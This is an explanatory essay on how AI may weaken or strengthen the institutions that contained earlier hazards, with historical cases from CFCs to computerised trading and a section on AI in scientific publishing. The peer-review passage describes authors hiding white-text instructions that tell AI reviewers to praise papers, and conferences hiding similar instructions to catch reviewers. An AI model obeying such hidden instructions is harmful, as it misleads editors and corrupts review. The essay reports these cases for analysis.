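# How AI changes the institutions that contained earlier technological risks

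## How earlier technological hazards were contained

During the twentieth century, governments began to contain dangerous technologies on a large scale. They phased out nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, made drug companies test medicines before selling them, and sent inspectors to keep count of nuclear material. The results were uneven, and the successes owed much to the fairly ordinary work of scientists who measured something odd, reporters who explained it, legislators, customs officers, and treaty negotiators.

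Scientists, journalists and officials help contain technological risks, and they now use artificial intelligence (AI) in their work. AI may therefore change how well a society handles risks of every kind, including those unrelated to computers, such as a new virus or a new industrial gas. A large literature covers the harm that AI systems might do themselves, which is a separate question. It is hard to judge whether a society's ability to handle risks is growing or shrinking without knowing which people and rules it depended on before.

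### Terms

A *hazard* is a source of possible large-scale harm, such as a chemical, a pathogen or a weapon. It is still a hazard after governments have contained it.

An *institution* is the set of lasting rules, roles and norms that organises an activity. Science, law and the press are institutions in this sense, while a particular laboratory, court or newspaper is an organisation. The distinction matters because either can fail while the other survives. A journal can go bankrupt while scientists elsewhere continue to check one another's results, and an agency can keep its building and budget while the habits that made it useful decay.

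*Epistemics* covers how people and institutions find out what is true and come to agree on it. Agreement can come years after the discovery. *State capacity* is a government's ability to carry out its decisions through staff, money, knowledge and authority. For example, a country may ratify a treaty on refrigerant gases but have no border staff who can identify the gas in a cylinder.

*Risk-handling capacity* is a society's general ability to notice hazards, decide what to do about them, limit them and recover from them. It is general because the same courts, universities and ministries deal with one hazard after another, so whatever strengthens or weakens these institutions affects how society handles all of them.

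### Six functions

Containing a hazard takes at least six kinds of work.

1. Finding the hazard. Somebody has to notice a harm, or predict it from theory, and publish the evidence in a form that others can check.
2. Deliberating in public. Journalists, campaigners, firms and politicians argue about how bad the hazard is and how much it is worth paying to reduce it. A finding that never gets this far can sit in a journal for decades.
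3. Making rules. A legislature or agency turns a general worry into limits precise enough for a factory manager to know whether the plant is breaking them.
4. Enforcing the rules. Officials issue licences, inspect, test samples and punish. State capacity counts for most here.
5. Coordinating between states. Gases and germs cross borders, and so do factories looking for laxer rules.
6. Responding to a crisis. Sometimes harm arrives faster than ordinary rule-making can move. Governments then have to act on poor information, and the public has to be willing to go along.

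One could divide the work differently, and a single body often does several of these jobs at once. It helps to keep them apart because they fail for different reasons. For example, a country with excellent atmospheric chemists may have a customs service that takes bribes.

### The ozone layer, 1974 to 2026

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Manufacturers began using them in refrigerators in the 1930s and later in aerosol sprays. They seemed close to ideal because they were neither flammable nor poisonous in normal use. According to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026), CFCs circulate in the lower atmosphere for decades without breaking down. In the stratosphere, ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it in a further reaction, and can then react with another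 ozone molecule. Ozone absorbs the ultraviolet light that damages DNA, so less ozone means more skin cancer and cataracts.

In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, predicted in the journal *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would destroy ozone in the stratosphere. They had a mechanism and an estimate, but nobody had measured any loss. The argument was public and at times bitter. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, wanted proof before regulation. American newspapers took up the story, many shoppers gave up spray cans, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most aerosols. They were still used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and solvents.

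In 1985, eleven years after scientists predicted ozone loss, the British Antarctic Survey reported from ground measurements at Halley Research Station that the ozone overhead was thinning sharply each spring. Satellite measurements then showed that the thinning covered an area the size of a continent. Scientists measure the ozone overhead in Dobson units, 100 of which would form a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at standard temperature and pressure. Before 1979 they had never observed a value below 220, which is now the threshold that defines the ozone hole. According to NASA, the lowest value of the season was 194 in 1979, 173 in 1982, 154 in 1983, 124 in 1985 and 73 in 1994.

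Governments had already adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985, two months before the Halley paper appeared. Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* (2025) describes how the convention recognised ozone loss as a global problem and gave countries a framework for joint research, observation and assessment. It set no limits on any chemical. The limits came with the Montreal Protocol, which governments adopted on 16 September 1987 and which took effect in 1989. Its first version covered a short list, mainly CFCs and the halons used in fire extinguishers, and required industrial countries only to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s. That alone would have been too little, but the negotiators had designed the treaty so that they could tighten it as the science improved, and they did so repeatedly. It now controls nearly 100 substances, according to *Expanding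 the Watch*, from the World Meteorological Organization, the UN agency for weather and climate. The most recent large addition was the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). These replaced CFCs in cooling equipment and do not harm ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases.

Every country has ratified the Protocol, which is rare for a treaty. Two provisions help explain this. Members may not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which made staying out expensive. Since the early 1990s, a Multilateral Fund has also helped poorer countries pay to phase out the chemicals.

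Enforcement falls to national governments and is mostly routine administration. When the treaty's members met in Kigali in November 2026, Rwanda's environment minister, Bernadette Arakwiye, listed the tools as licensing systems, quotas, standards and the training of technicians. "Signals only matter when they are backed by clear rules," she said, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had estimated that these measures would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029. Governments agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years, the Ozone Secretariat reports.

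The same meeting exposed gaps in the system. Atmospheric measurements of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, point to a different level of emissions than countries' reports do. Members agreed to encourage voluntary data sharing and asked for more analysis, but they could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade. The Protocol also has an old exemption for ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because its negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, argue that industrial emissions are now slowing the ozone layer's recovery.

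Still, there is little doubt about the main result, which is that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The atmosphere responds far more slowly because the gases already released last so long. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) reports that their levels over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since about 2000, relative to levels before the ozone hole. According to WMO, the official 2022 assessment, the latest complete edition, expected ozone to return to its 1980 values by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies stay in place. An executive summary of the next edition is already out, and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) says the full report is due at the end of 2026. Antarctic recovery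 may come later than expected, since Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research in which industrial leaks and space debris delay it by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is poor evidence of whether the ozone layer is recovering. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, and NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. Paul Newman, a University of Maryland scientist who has long led NASA's ozone research team, estimates that the hole could have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

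The ozone case offers few lessons about crisis response. The discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 was a shock, and governments had a treaty within about two and a half years, which is fast for diplomacy. But they didn't have to close schools or ration vaccines within days, so a pandemic is a much harder test of crisis response.

### What the gas left alone

CFCs did their damage through chlorine and ultraviolet light, neither of which affected how chemists worked. The Halley team used a Dobson spectrophotometer, an optical instrument designed in the 1920s, and NOAA still uses one at the South Pole. Newspapers covered the ozone hole with the same reporters and editorial habits they brought to other stories. Diplomats bargained over CFCs much as they bargained over fish or tariffs, in meetings, through interpreters, with instructions from their capitals.

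The companies that made the gas used their money and lobbyists to slow regulation. Tobacco and lead producers did the same, for longer and with more success. Hazardous products can affect the institutions that govern them in this way, but the influence comes from the owners' wealth, because the products themselves do not read, write, argue or inspect. Any profitable industry can use its wealth this way.

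AI systems do some of that work, and even the ozone institutions have begun to use such software. The Ozone Secretariat has a tool named OzoneGPT on its website, and the 2026 meeting agreed to use software to translate its documents. These changes are small and unlikely to affect the ozone layer, but they show how a technology can become part of the way a treaty operates, whereas CFCs were only a subject for its meetings to discuss.

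### The argument

The worry about AI and past experience can then take the form of three premises and a conclusion.

1. Institutions did most of the work of containing past technological hazards, as far as anyone contained them.
2. Most hazardous technologies left those institutions able to work.
3. AI acts on those institutions directly.
4. The record of past containment is therefore weaker evidence about AI than it would be about one more dangerous chemical.

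Luck and economics helped a great deal in containing CFCs, which had only a few large producers and substitutes that turned out to be affordable. But although the chemistry was available, it took the threat of regulation to bring those substitutes to market. DuPont cut back its research on them in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and revived it once controls were in prospect. The containment of other hazards may owe more to luck, which is why the first premise is only that institutions did "most of the work".

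The second premise also has exceptions. For instance, the printing press and nuclear weapons changed the governments that had to deal with them. If such cases are common and institutions coped with them, the past is a better guide to AI than the argument implies.

The third premise depends heavily on what "directly" means. AI can draft a scientific paper, a news story or a legal submission, and it can sort through an inspector's files. These abilities make the premise plausible, but the size of the effect remains uncertain and may well differ between a laboratory and a foreign ministry.

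Suppose a town's fire brigade has put out every fire for fifty years. The town has good reason to be confident that the brigade will put out the next one. If the town then replaces the crew, the engines and the hydrants, the fifty-year record becomes weaker evidence about the next fire, whether the new brigade is better or worse than the old one.

The conclusion therefore leaves open whether AI's effect is good or bad. Better software might help scientists trace the missing HFC-23 emissions to a region or even a plant. Similar software might also help a plant's owner produce years of consistent, false records, which an overworked ministry would have to distinguish from real ones.

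## Earlier technologies that changed the institutions governing them

The claim that a technology left institutions able to work is more plausible for refrigerant gases than for the printing press or the atomic bomb. Railways, telegraphs, leaded petrol and computerised trading also raise doubts. All of these technologies test the second premise of the argument about AI.

### What counts as a change

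A technology transforms an institution when it changes who decides, what they can know, or how fast they must act. Moving authority over freight charges from a legislature to a commission changes who decides. A law making a branch of physics secret changes what people can know, as does an instrument that shows them something new. A missile that arrives in half an hour changes how fast a government must act.

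The change also has to be big enough that the old arrangement stops working, or nearly any tool would count. Ministries that bought typewriters, for example, went on making the same decisions. A technology also doesn't count just because its hazards led to a reform. The US Congress tightened drug testing in 1962 after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects, but thalidomide had not stopped anyone from deciding, learning or acting. CFCs are excluded for the same reason.

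An institution that changes may work better or worse than before. The change may come from the technology itself or from the wealth of the people who sell it, and the two can be hard to separate, as in the case of leaded petrol.

### Printing

Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable metal type in Mainz by about 1450. Until then, scribes copied books by hand and added new mistakes with each copy, so two astronomers in different cities could not assume that they had the same numbers. A printed edition gave hundreds of readers nearly identical pages. A reader who found an error could write to the printer, who could correct it in the next edition.

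The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein made the classic case for the importance of printing in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979). One of her examples is the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, who in 1563, aged sixteen, watched Jupiter and Saturn pass close together and checked the date against two sets of printed tables. The older tables were wrong by about a month and the newer ones, which used Copernicus's system, by a few days. Because he owned both books, Brahe could find errors in the work of established astronomers while still a student.

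Printing also changed the work of censors. The archbishop of Mainz ordered books to be censored in 1485. In 1515, Pope Leo X told printers throughout Latin Christendom to get approval before publishing, and the Church issued its first general list of banned books in 1559. In England, the Crown gave the Stationers' Company, a London trade guild, control over most printing in 1557, and in return the guild hunted down illegal presses.

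These controls did a lot of harm, but they often failed because Europe had many rulers who did not agree. After the Inquisition condemned Galileo in 1633, he published his next major book in Leiden, in the Dutch Republic. In 1665 the Royal Society's secretary, Henry Oldenburg, started the *Philosophical Transactions* in London, now the oldest scientific journal still in print. Parliament let England's licensing law lapse in 1695.

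Adrian Johns disputes part of Eisenstein's account in *The Nature of the Book* (1998). He argues that early printed books were often pirated, garbled or falsely attributed, and that readers had little reason to trust a text just because it was printed. Printers, booksellers and learned societies had to build that trust over generations. The press was equally useful for spreading nonsense, such as the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a witch-hunting manual from the 1480s that went through many editions. If Johns is right, printing gave science an opportunity, but people needed about two centuries to build the institutions that used it well.

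### Railways and the telegraph

Railways changed who regulated freight charges in the United States. In the 1860s, a merchant who objected to a charge could complain to the state legislature or sue. But railway lines crossed state borders, and their owners often charged more for a short journey on a route without competition than for a longer one on a route with it. They also gave large customers secret rebates, so a farmer could not find out what his competitors were paying. Several Midwestern states capped charges in the early 1870s. The Supreme Court upheld such laws in 1877 but ruled in 1886 that states could not regulate journeys that crossed their borders, which left much of the traffic outside their control.

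Congress filled the gap on 4 February 1887 with the Interstate Commerce Act. The act required railroads to charge reasonable rates and publish them, banned rebates, and created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), whose five members heard complaints. The ICC was the first independent regulatory commission in the federal government, and Congress later used the same design to regulate many other industries, including stockbroking.

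The ICC was weak at first. Courts reopened its findings, and in 1897 the Supreme Court held that it had no power to set rates. Congress did not grant that power until 1906. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president to leave the commission alone because it satisfied the public demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing.

Historians still disagree about whom the commission served. Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that railway managers wanted federal control because it would end their price wars. Albro Martin's *Enterprise Denied* (1971) instead blamed the ICC for holding rates so low after 1906 that railways could not invest. In both accounts, a body of specialists had taken over decisions that legislators, judges and railway owners used to make.

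The telegraph mainly made communication faster, but at some European borders clerks still wrote out each incoming message and handed it to a colleague from the next country, who translated it and sent it on. In 1865, twenty states met in Paris and founded the International Telegraph Union, which set common rules and tariffs. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, treats the union as the start of international technology regulation and writes that every major technology since then has prompted calls for new international laws and organisations. The telegraph helped states to coordinate, and they took only about two decades to build an organisation around it.

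David Paull Nickles's *Under the Wire* (2003) describes how the telegraph let foreign ministries direct their ambassadors more closely and left everyone less time to think in a crisis. In November 1861, during the American Civil War, a US warship stopped the British steamer *Trent* and seized two Confederate envoys. The first Atlantic cable had failed three years earlier, so the news took nearly three weeks to reach London. British ministers had time to soften their demands, tempers cooled in Washington, and Abraham Lincoln's government released the men. In July 1914, by contrast, Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to answer an ultimatum, and telegrams crossed one another across Europe while governments tried to work out what their allies had promised.

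Slow communication had also led to wars. The United States declared war on Britain in June 1812, two days after the British government announced it would drop the trade restrictions that were a main American grievance. The telegraph prevented that kind of accident but made another kind more likely, and it is hard to say which has killed more people.

### Nuclear weapons

Institutions changed fastest in response to nuclear weapons. The United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, and within a year Congress passed a law that made a whole area of knowledge secret.

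*Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog Restricted Data, describes an American plan from the spring of 1946 that relied on physical control of nuclear materials and explicitly not on secrecy. But in April a Senate committee added a harsh secrecy provision to the bill that became the Atomic Energy Act. A history of classification on the Federation of American Scientists' website describes the act and its 1954 successor as the only US statutes to set up a programme for restricting information. The 1946 act moved control of atomic energy from the Army to a civilian, five-member Atomic Energy Commission but kept the Army's wartime restrictions.

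The protected category, "Restricted Data", covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate power. Physics World reports Wellerstein's point that this could be read to mean that nuclear weapons information is "born secret", no matter who creates it or where. A physicist who worked out such information alone might be breaking the law by telling a friend. In its summary of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*, the publisher describes such total secrecy as nearly unprecedented and foreign to American science.

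Secrecy made the hazard harder to study. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear technology, judged its safety and controlled much of the evidence, and Congress did not separate promotion from regulation until 1974. Corrections came largely from people whom the secrecy law could not reach. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* recounts how fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 gave all 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, radiation sickness. Japanese scientists analysed the ash from its deck and published the results. From 1958, researchers and volunteers in St Louis collected children's milk teeth and measured the strontium-90 that nuclear tests had left in them. In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing above ground.

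The law also proved hard to apply. In 1979, the US government went to court to stop a magazine from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland was a journalist with no security clearance or access to Restricted Data. The government eventually dropped the case. Physics Today asks whether the design had really been a secret if Morland could uncover it, and whether the government had given it away by trying to suppress his drawings.

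Nuclear weapons changed who decides on war. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Harry Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express approval. A 1948 policy paper formally left the decision to the president. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but by the 1960s a Soviet missile could reach the United States in about thirty minutes, too little time for Congress to debate. In *Bomb Power* (2010), the historian Garry Wills argues that the habits of secrecy and sole command spread from the bomb to the rest of the presidency. Even a president could be killed or respond too slowly, so in the late 1950s Dwight Eisenhower authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in an emergency.

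International institutions took much longer to adapt. According to Röhrlich, governments needed over a decade after the war to build the first international nuclear authority.

### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol damaged the institutions of one branch of science. In 1921, Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, the rattle of fuel igniting too early. Petrol stations began selling leaded petrol in 1923. In October 1924, workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate, and five died. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that 30 tons of lead dust a year would settle on New York's Fifth Avenue.

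Public institutions reacted quickly. Several cities and states banned leaded gasoline, although Environmental History's *Ethyl lead gas history* notes that later reporters forgot these bans and described a much later ordinance as the first of its kind. The head of the US Public Health Service called a conference in May 1925. His expert committee reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban but wanted further studies as more people used the fuel. The industry paid for these studies because the government did not.

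For the next forty years, most research on the subject came from Robert Kehoe, who ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati with the industry's money. He was also medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors, Standard Oil and DuPont had set up to make and sell the additive. According to Nedrelow's student essay, *Using ToxicDocs in the Classroom*, letters in the company archives show that Kehoe warned, mostly in private, about the danger of lead paint to children. The essay attributes his reticence to his funding. More than thirty years after the first alarm, Kehoe wrote in *Tetraethyl Lead*, a paper that carried the university's address, that few people still seemed concerned about the additive and that industry had the occupational hazards under control.

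Money explains most of this, but leaded petrol itself also made its harm harder to prove. Researchers needed to compare people exposed to it with people who had little lead in their bodies, and by mid-century such people were hard to find. Kehoe had looked for them in a Mexican farming village, where people had little contact with cars but ate from lead-glazed pottery. He found lead in their bodies and took this as a sign that some lead in the body was natural.

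Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to the subject from outside medicine. He had been using lead isotopes to measure the age of the Earth, and stray lead kept contaminating his samples, so he built an exceptionally clean laboratory. In 1965, he argued that Kehoe had mistaken typical lead levels for natural ones and that Americans carried far more lead than their ancestors. The oil industry stopped funding him, but he had other support. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), founded in 1970, issued its first limits on lead in petrol in 1973. It helped that lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were about to fit for other reasons. The final ban on leaded fuel for American road cars took effect in 1996.

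Historians have told this story in incompatible ways. Bill Kovarik's *ETHYL* lists earlier accounts that treated the additive as a heroic invention, as General Motors' way to compete with Ford, and, in the work of David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz, as a case of industry dominating science. The harm to health is less open to interpretation. The Nation (2000) estimated that about 68 million young children had toxic exposures to lead from petrol between 1927 and 1987, a figure it called conservative.

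### Computerised trading

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates shares and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, so the two agencies investigated together.

Their joint report blamed a large sale of futures contracts whose price follows an index of 500 big companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, an investor wanted to sell 75,000 contracts and used a program that set its pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. Volume is a poor guide in a panic. Fast-trading firms passed the contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised volume and made the program sell faster. It finished within twenty minutes. Meanwhile, some firms that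 normally stood ready to buy withdrew, and a few shares sold for a penny.

Another piece of software stopped the fall. The Chicago exchange's system detected a likely cascade at 2:45:28 pm and paused trading in the contract for five seconds, after which the price rebounded, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). No official could have made that decision in time, and the pause worked because somebody at the exchange had thought about the problem years earlier.

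Explaining the crash took far longer. The agencies published preliminary findings after twelve days and their main report on 30 September, 147 days after the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, said that dozens of economists and other specialists had needed four months to assemble and process data on a few hours of trading, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves National Market System to Better Track Trades* (2012). Gregg Berman, who worked on the investigation, recalled in Markets Media's *SEC Trading and Markets Roundtable* (2012) that most people pictured the agency watching the whole market on one big computer, which it did not have.

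The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) shows why the work was so slow. Each exchange kept records in its own format. One widely used data source listed the date of each trade but not the time, and a single customer could appear under different names at different brokers. The brokerage industry's own regulator ran 40 billion checks a day on incoming data, rejected about 425,000 reports a day for errors, and usually could not begin to look for misconduct across firms until five business days later. SEC staff could not accurately reconstruct the lists of buy and sell orders from 6 May. The official explanation was also incomplete. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with manipulation that had contributed to the crash.

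Regulators approved automatic pauses for individual shares within about five weeks of the crash. The records took much longer to fix. On 26 May 2010, the SEC proposed a single database of all orders, the Consolidated Audit Trail. An SEC official told Markets Media that the agency had largely written the proposal before the crash. The SEC adopted the rule in July 2012, after replacing real-time reporting with a deadline of 8 am the next day, and approved a detailed plan in 2016. Brokers began reporting in 2020.

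The database now works and has replaced some older systems, but sixteen years after the crash, officials are still arguing about who should run it and pay for it. SEC (2026) says that its running costs have grown well beyond the 2016 estimate. That estimate was at most $55 million a year, and a later projection passed $248 million (InvestmentNews, *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback*). In July 2025, a federal appeals court threw out the method for sharing those costs (Sidley, 2025, *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail*). The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, wants to repeal the 2012 rule and have the agency take over the database, probably by late 2027 (Atkins, 2026, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*). In October, the SEC notified the White House of a planned rule (Corso, 2026, *SEC Advances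 Plans To Alter Market Surveillance Tool*).

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie shows in *Trading at the Speed of Light* (2021) that regulation also shaped the technology used in high-speed trading. Index futures trade in Chicago under one regulator, and shares in New Jersey under another. Prices often move first in Chicago, so firms compete to send price changes to New Jersey a few millionths of a second sooner.

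### The cases compared

The table sorts the effects by the six functions of risk handling. The dates are approximate because each technology arrived gradually.

| Technology | Functions most affected | Years taken | Direction | Could other institutions correct the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | Finding hazards, deliberation, rule-making | About 35 to the Mainz censorship order, about 215 to the *Philosophical Transactions* | Mixed for generations, then strongly positive | Yes, mainly because printers could move to another country |
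| Railways | Rule-making, enforcement | 57, from the first American passenger line in 1830 to the ICC | Positive after a weak start, though historians dispute who gained | Yes. Congress strengthened the ICC in 1906 |
| Telegraph | Coordination, crisis response, deliberation | 21, from the first American line in 1844 to the Telegraph Union | Better coordination, less time in a crisis | Partly. Nobody found a way to slow down July 1914 |
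| Nuclear weapons | Finding hazards, crisis response | 1 to the secrecy law, 3 to the policy on presidential control | Negative for outside scrutiny, mixed for control of use | Partly. Scientists exposed fallout, but nobody can review a launch order in time |
| Leaded petrol | Finding hazards | 3 until industry took over the research, then 47 to the first EPA limits | Negative | Yes, but only after decades of harm |
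| Computerised trading | Enforcement, crisis response | About 39, from electronic share quotes in 1971 to the flash crash, then 10 to the first audit reports | Regulators fell behind, then partly caught up | Yes. The exchange's pause took seconds, while the records took a decade |

### How much of the premise survives

"Mostly intact" is too strong, because all six technologies in the table changed who decided, what they could know or how fast they had to act, and several did so permanently. The table can't show how common such changes are, though, because it contains only well-known candidates. A list that began with CFCs, thalidomide and the pesticide DDT would support the premise much better.

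Earlier changes varied in speed, so the claim can't be defended by saying they were slow. Printing and railways changed institutions slowly, but the American nuclear secrecy law took a year, and industry took over research on leaded petrol within about three years. Corrections were reliably slow. Apart from the automatic pauses in share trading, almost every correction in the table took a decade or more.

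It is more plausible that earlier changes affected fewer functions at once. Nuclear secrecy was sudden, but it left the courts, newspapers and most of medicine working roughly as before. Leaded petrol corrupted research on lead but not physics or astronomy. Printing eventually affected nearly every function, but over centuries. The telegraph fits this pattern least well, because within about thirty years it had changed diplomacy, news reporting, military command and the pricing of shares and grain. But it had little effect on how chemists tested samples or how inspectors examined factories. Social media may come closer to AI in both speed and breadth.

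Corrections usually came from outside the damaged institution. Galileo had a Dutch publisher, the crew of the *Lucky Dragon* had Japanese chemists, and Patterson had a job and a clean laboratory that did not depend on the oil industry. Nobody had planned for them to correct mistakes. They could help because the technology had not changed their own institutions.

The record therefore better supports the weaker premise that hazardous technologies have often transformed one or two of the institutions that governed them, but seldom most of them within a few decades, so someone outside the affected institutions could usually notice the damage and repair it. The argument about AI can still be made from this premise, but it then depends on whether AI changes many functions at once and whether it leaves anyone in Patterson's position.

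## What AI does to the science that finds hazards

Clair Patterson had to get his lead measurements past reviewers, then wait while other laboratories and official committees weighed them against the industry's research. Evidence about most hazards goes through a similar process. A scientist chooses a question and produces a result, reviewers read it, other scientists repeat the work, and a panel assesses the whole literature. AI affects each step, but it speeds up some far more than others.

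### Choosing questions

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), Hao and colleagues examined about 41 million papers in six natural sciences, including biology, medicine and chemistry. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods, from early machine learning to chatbots. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became team leaders 1.37 years earlier.

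They measured the breadth of research by representing each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. In samples of equal size, the AI papers covered 4.63% less of that space than other papers. Later papers that built on the AI papers were 22% less likely to engage with one another, so attention gathered around a few popular results.

A loss of 4.63% is small, and the researchers say they cannot fully establish cause and effect, since ambitious scientists may simply take up AI sooner. They also note that a narrower focus can help replication, because more people work on the same problem. For hazards, though, the direction of the shift is worrying, because AI works best where there are already plenty of data and a new hazard usually has very few. *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, from the UChicago Data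 Science Institute, reports that the researchers want AI that helps scientists collect new kinds of data instead of only analysing what they have.

### Producing papers

Language models have made papers much quicker to write. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and 28,000 peer-review reports. They used statistical traces of language models in abstracts to date each scientist's first apparent use, then compared output before and after. Output rose by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on the field and the author's background. Researchers at Asian institutions, many of whom write English as a second language, had the largest gains.

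The study also found that good writing no longer indicates good research. Before language models, papers in more complex prose tended to be better, presumably because people who took care over their sentences also took care over their experiments. Among papers that showed signs of a language model, more complex prose went with weaker work. An editor with 200 submissions could once judge roughly from the first page which ones deserved a close reading. Losing that shortcut has some benefits, because it was unfair to people writing in a foreign language, but editors have no equally quick replacement.

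Scientists who used language models also cited a wider range of work, including books and newer, less popular papers, which is some evidence against the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found. Mathijs de Vaan, who co-wrote the study, says in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) that his team counted only citations it could confirm were real and is studying invented ones separately.

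Formulaic papers have multiplied in epidemiology, the study of disease in populations. Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, searched for papers that used NHANES, a free US government health survey, to link a single factor to a single disease. They found about four a year between 2014 and 2021, and 190 between January and early October 2024. When they corrected a group of 28 such papers on depression for the number of comparisons, fewer than half of the associations remained statistically significant. The researchers suspected AI and paper mills, companies that sell ready-made papers, but could not prove which papers had involved either. NHANES also measures lead and many other chemicals in Americans' blood and urine, so the many false findings now make a real warning from the survey harder to notice.

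### Reviewing

In peer review, two or three specialists read a paper before a journal accepts it. Journals rarely pay these reviewers and struggle to find enough of them. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) estimated that language models had written or heavily altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, later examined nearly 76,000 reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and classed 21% as entirely AI-written. AI researchers are the most likely to use such tools, so the share may well be lower at a toxicology journal.

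Some authors exploit this. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reported that instructions aimed at AI reviewers had reached published papers. An author can put these instructions in white type on a white page, where a human reader will miss them but a language model will read them. Conference organisers now use the same trick to catch reviewers who use AI, as Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) noted in July. ICML, another machine-learning conference, hid instructions in its 2026 submissions that made a language model insert certain phrases into a review. The organisers caught several hundred reviewers using AI after agreeing not to, and rejected nearly 500 papers by those reviewers.

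Preprint servers have mostly responded by restricting who can post. Since October 2025, arXiv, the main server for physics, mathematics and computer science, has refused survey articles and opinion papers in computer science unless a journal or conference has already reviewed them. Since January 2026, a university email address alone has no longer been enough for a newcomer to post. These rules keep out a lot of junk, but they also make it harder for outsiders to post, and outsiders corrected several of the mistakes described in the previous section.

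AI can also improve reviews. At ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on about 20,000 reviews, in which some reviewers privately received feedback from a language model on comments that were vague or mistaken. About 27% of those who got this feedback revised their reviews. People still judged the papers and the software checked their reviews, which seems much safer than the reverse, partly because reviewers who hand over the judgement may eventually lose the skill. A single model reviewing thousands of papers can also make the same mistake in every one.

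### Fraud and replication

Organised scientific fraud was growing before most scientists had heard of ChatGPT. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied paper mills, the brokers who place their papers, and the journals that accept them. They combined lists of suspected fakes with retraction records and looked for patterns such as the same image in supposedly unrelated papers. According to daily.dev, the number of suspected paper-mill articles doubles every 1.5 years, while the literature as a whole doubles every 15. At the journal PLOS ONE, 0.25% of editors handled 30.2% of the retracted articles.

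Part of that growth may reflect better detection, since volunteers have become better at spotting fakes, but that can't easily explain a tenfold difference in doubling time. *Fraudulent publication growth is outpacing legitimate science* (2025), from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), stresses that the problem is far larger than the measures against it. AI makes each fake cheaper to produce and harder to recognise, because a mill no longer needs to copy text or images. Reese Richardson told The Debrief that a system unprepared for existing fraud is certainly not ready for generative AI.

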